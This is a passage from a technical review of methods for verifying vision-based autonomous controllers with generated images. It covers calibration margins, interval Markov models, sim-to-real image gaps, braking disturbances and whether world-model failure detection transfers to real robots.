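where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, r is 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest distance. The next run will stay within this margin with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the distribution of distances. For α = 0.01, the margin is the largest of the 99 distances, and with fewer than 99 runs the method gives no finite margin at all.

If the 95th distance is 0.3 metres and the small network provably stays within 1 metre of the lane centre, the image-based controller stays within 1.3 metres with at least 95% probability.

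They also tried a version in which the verifier adds a margin to the small network's output commands at every step, so the margin's effect passes through the dynamics and may grow during the run. They tested both versions on simulated pendulum, MountainCar and CartPole control tasks.

The same calculation could connect a surrogate system to a vehicle. If the generator has no latent variables, each starting state leads to a single surrogate run, which an engineer can compare with a real run from the same state. If it has latent variables, one starting state can lead to several surrogate runs, and the engineer would first have to decide which one to compare.

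The method calibrates on the largest distance over each entire run, which avoids a problem with some earlier models of perception. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* points out that these models have only probabilistic soundness guarantees, which do not translate into probabilities for the safety of the whole system.

If the engineer calibrates in summer, the 95% may not hold in snow. As with the miss rate, the calibration runs could serve as a direct test of safety, but the engineer can reuse a margin for a different safety property, such as a narrower lane, without driving again.

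*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* addresses changed conditions with interval Markov decision processes, which describe a system by giving a range for the probability of moving from one state to another. Suppose the chance of a serious perception error on any one image is between 1% and 3%, independently of earlier images. Over 16 images, the chance of at least one error is then between 15% and 39%. If new data suggest a rate of 5%, a guarantee based on the original range no longer applies. The method produces a guarantee that adapts to the conditions at test time. Its tests used an artificial perception model and MountainCar.

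### When the "real" camera is a simulator

In most of these studies, the "real" images are also computer graphics. Geng and colleagues report that their decoder is closer to the "real camera" than a GAN is, but by "real camera" they mean the image output of CARLA and three simple control tasks.

| Study | Source of the reference images | Physical vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | X-Plane | None |
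| Cai and colleagues | X-Plane and CARLA | None |
| Geng and colleagues | CARLA and three control exercises | None |
| Akinwande and colleagues | X-Plane and CARLA | None |
| Ma and colleagues | X-Plane, CARLA, AirSim and a model city | One-tenth-scale car |

The gap between simulated images and real photographs adds to the one between generated and simulated images. If every simulated image lies within ε₁ of a generated one, and every real photograph lies within ε₂ of a simulated one at the same state, then every photograph lies within ε₁ + ε₂ of a generated image. The theorem of Ma and colleagues then applies with ε = ε₁ + ε₂. None of these studies measures ε₂.

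For the taxiing aircraft, measuring the difference between generated and real images would require photographs from a real wing camera at known positions on the same runway. An engineer with those photographs could compare them directly with the generated images, without going through the simulator. Akinwande and colleagues name training on real camera data as a next step.

The only real images in the table are the 400 from the model city, and the generator was trained on them. Even if all of them had been held out from training and each had a close match, the sample is so small that the miss rate could still be as high as 0.75% per image at 95% confidence.

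The theorem also assumes that D describes the vehicle's motion exactly. Akinwande and colleagues include a set of possible disturbances in their general formulation, but set it to zero for both taxiing and braking. In the braking model, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second stops within about 25 metres. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 6 metres per second every second, the car needs about 33 metres. A proof that the car stops in time from 28 metres away would then not hold for the real car, even if every generated image were perfect.

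A verifier can allow for this by adding a range of decelerations to D. Setting the range requires measurements of the vehicle, but physical quantities like deceleration are much easier to measure than the set of images a camera might record.

### Do failures in learned models recur on real machines?

The best evidence for a surrogate system would be a record of successful predictions about a physical one. Akinwande and colleagues write that failures found in world models have been shown to transfer to real systems, citing Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*. But the contributions Ward's team list concern detecting failures while a robot is working, not whether failures found in a world model transfer to a real system.

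The world model predicts a robot's next camera images and joint positions from its recent history. It learns only from successful runs, so its predictions should become less certain when something unusual happens. A monitor raises an alarm when this uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

In one experiment, a simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block into a slot. Ward and colleagues trained the model on 1,028 normal runs. They then forced failures by changing the block's colour or reducing its friction, with 512 runs for each of four changes. The model's uncertainty was generally higher in these runs than in normal ones.

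They also used recordings of real two-armed robots handling cables in a data centre. Their method had a failure detection rate 3.8% higher than the next best learning-based method, with about a twentieth as many trainable parameters. This shows that a learned model can help recognise failures on real hardware, but it does not test whether a failure first found inside the model will later occur on the robot.

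A monitor of this kind could still complement a proof by warning when the camera's images no longer resemble the data used to build the generator. However, Ward and colleagues choose the threshold to limit false alarms on normal runs, which does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. They also warn that wear, sensor drift or a changed environment can invalidate the limit on false alarms.

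*FlightDiffusion* (Serpiva, Lykov and colleagues, 2025) generates first-person video with matching actions to train autonomous drones rather than verify them. A drone may learn to fly well from video with small errors, but a proof that relies on the same video could miss a failure because of those errors.

Interest in more direct tests is growing. *WorldFailBench (2026)* tests whether world models understand the failures of robot controllers, and it cites several other benchmarks of how faithfully such models simulate robots. These models predict the effects of actions as well as the images, so a good result for one would not show that a state-to-image generator is accurate.

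Comparing overall success rates would not be enough to validate a proof. Suppose an engineer tries 1,000 starting states both in the surrogate system and on a test track, and the vehicle fails from 100 of them in each case. The success rates are identical, but the failures may overlap almost completely or not at all:

| | Mostly the same failures | Entirely different failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in both | 90 | 0 |
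| Fails only in the surrogate system | 10 | 100 |
| Fails only on the track | 10 | 100 |
| Safe in both | 890 | 800 |

The third row matters most, because a verifier could have proved those starting states safe. Replaying the surrogate's collisions on the track would never reveal these states, so the engineer has to drive from states that the verifier has approved. If 300 independent runs from randomly chosen approved states all stay safe, the failure rate among such states is below 1% with 95% confidence.

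A miniature car would suit this test because it does little damage when it leaves its lane. Ma and colleagues had both the car and the proofs, but the conference paper reports the car's rewards and not how often it left the lane from starting states that had passed the analysis.
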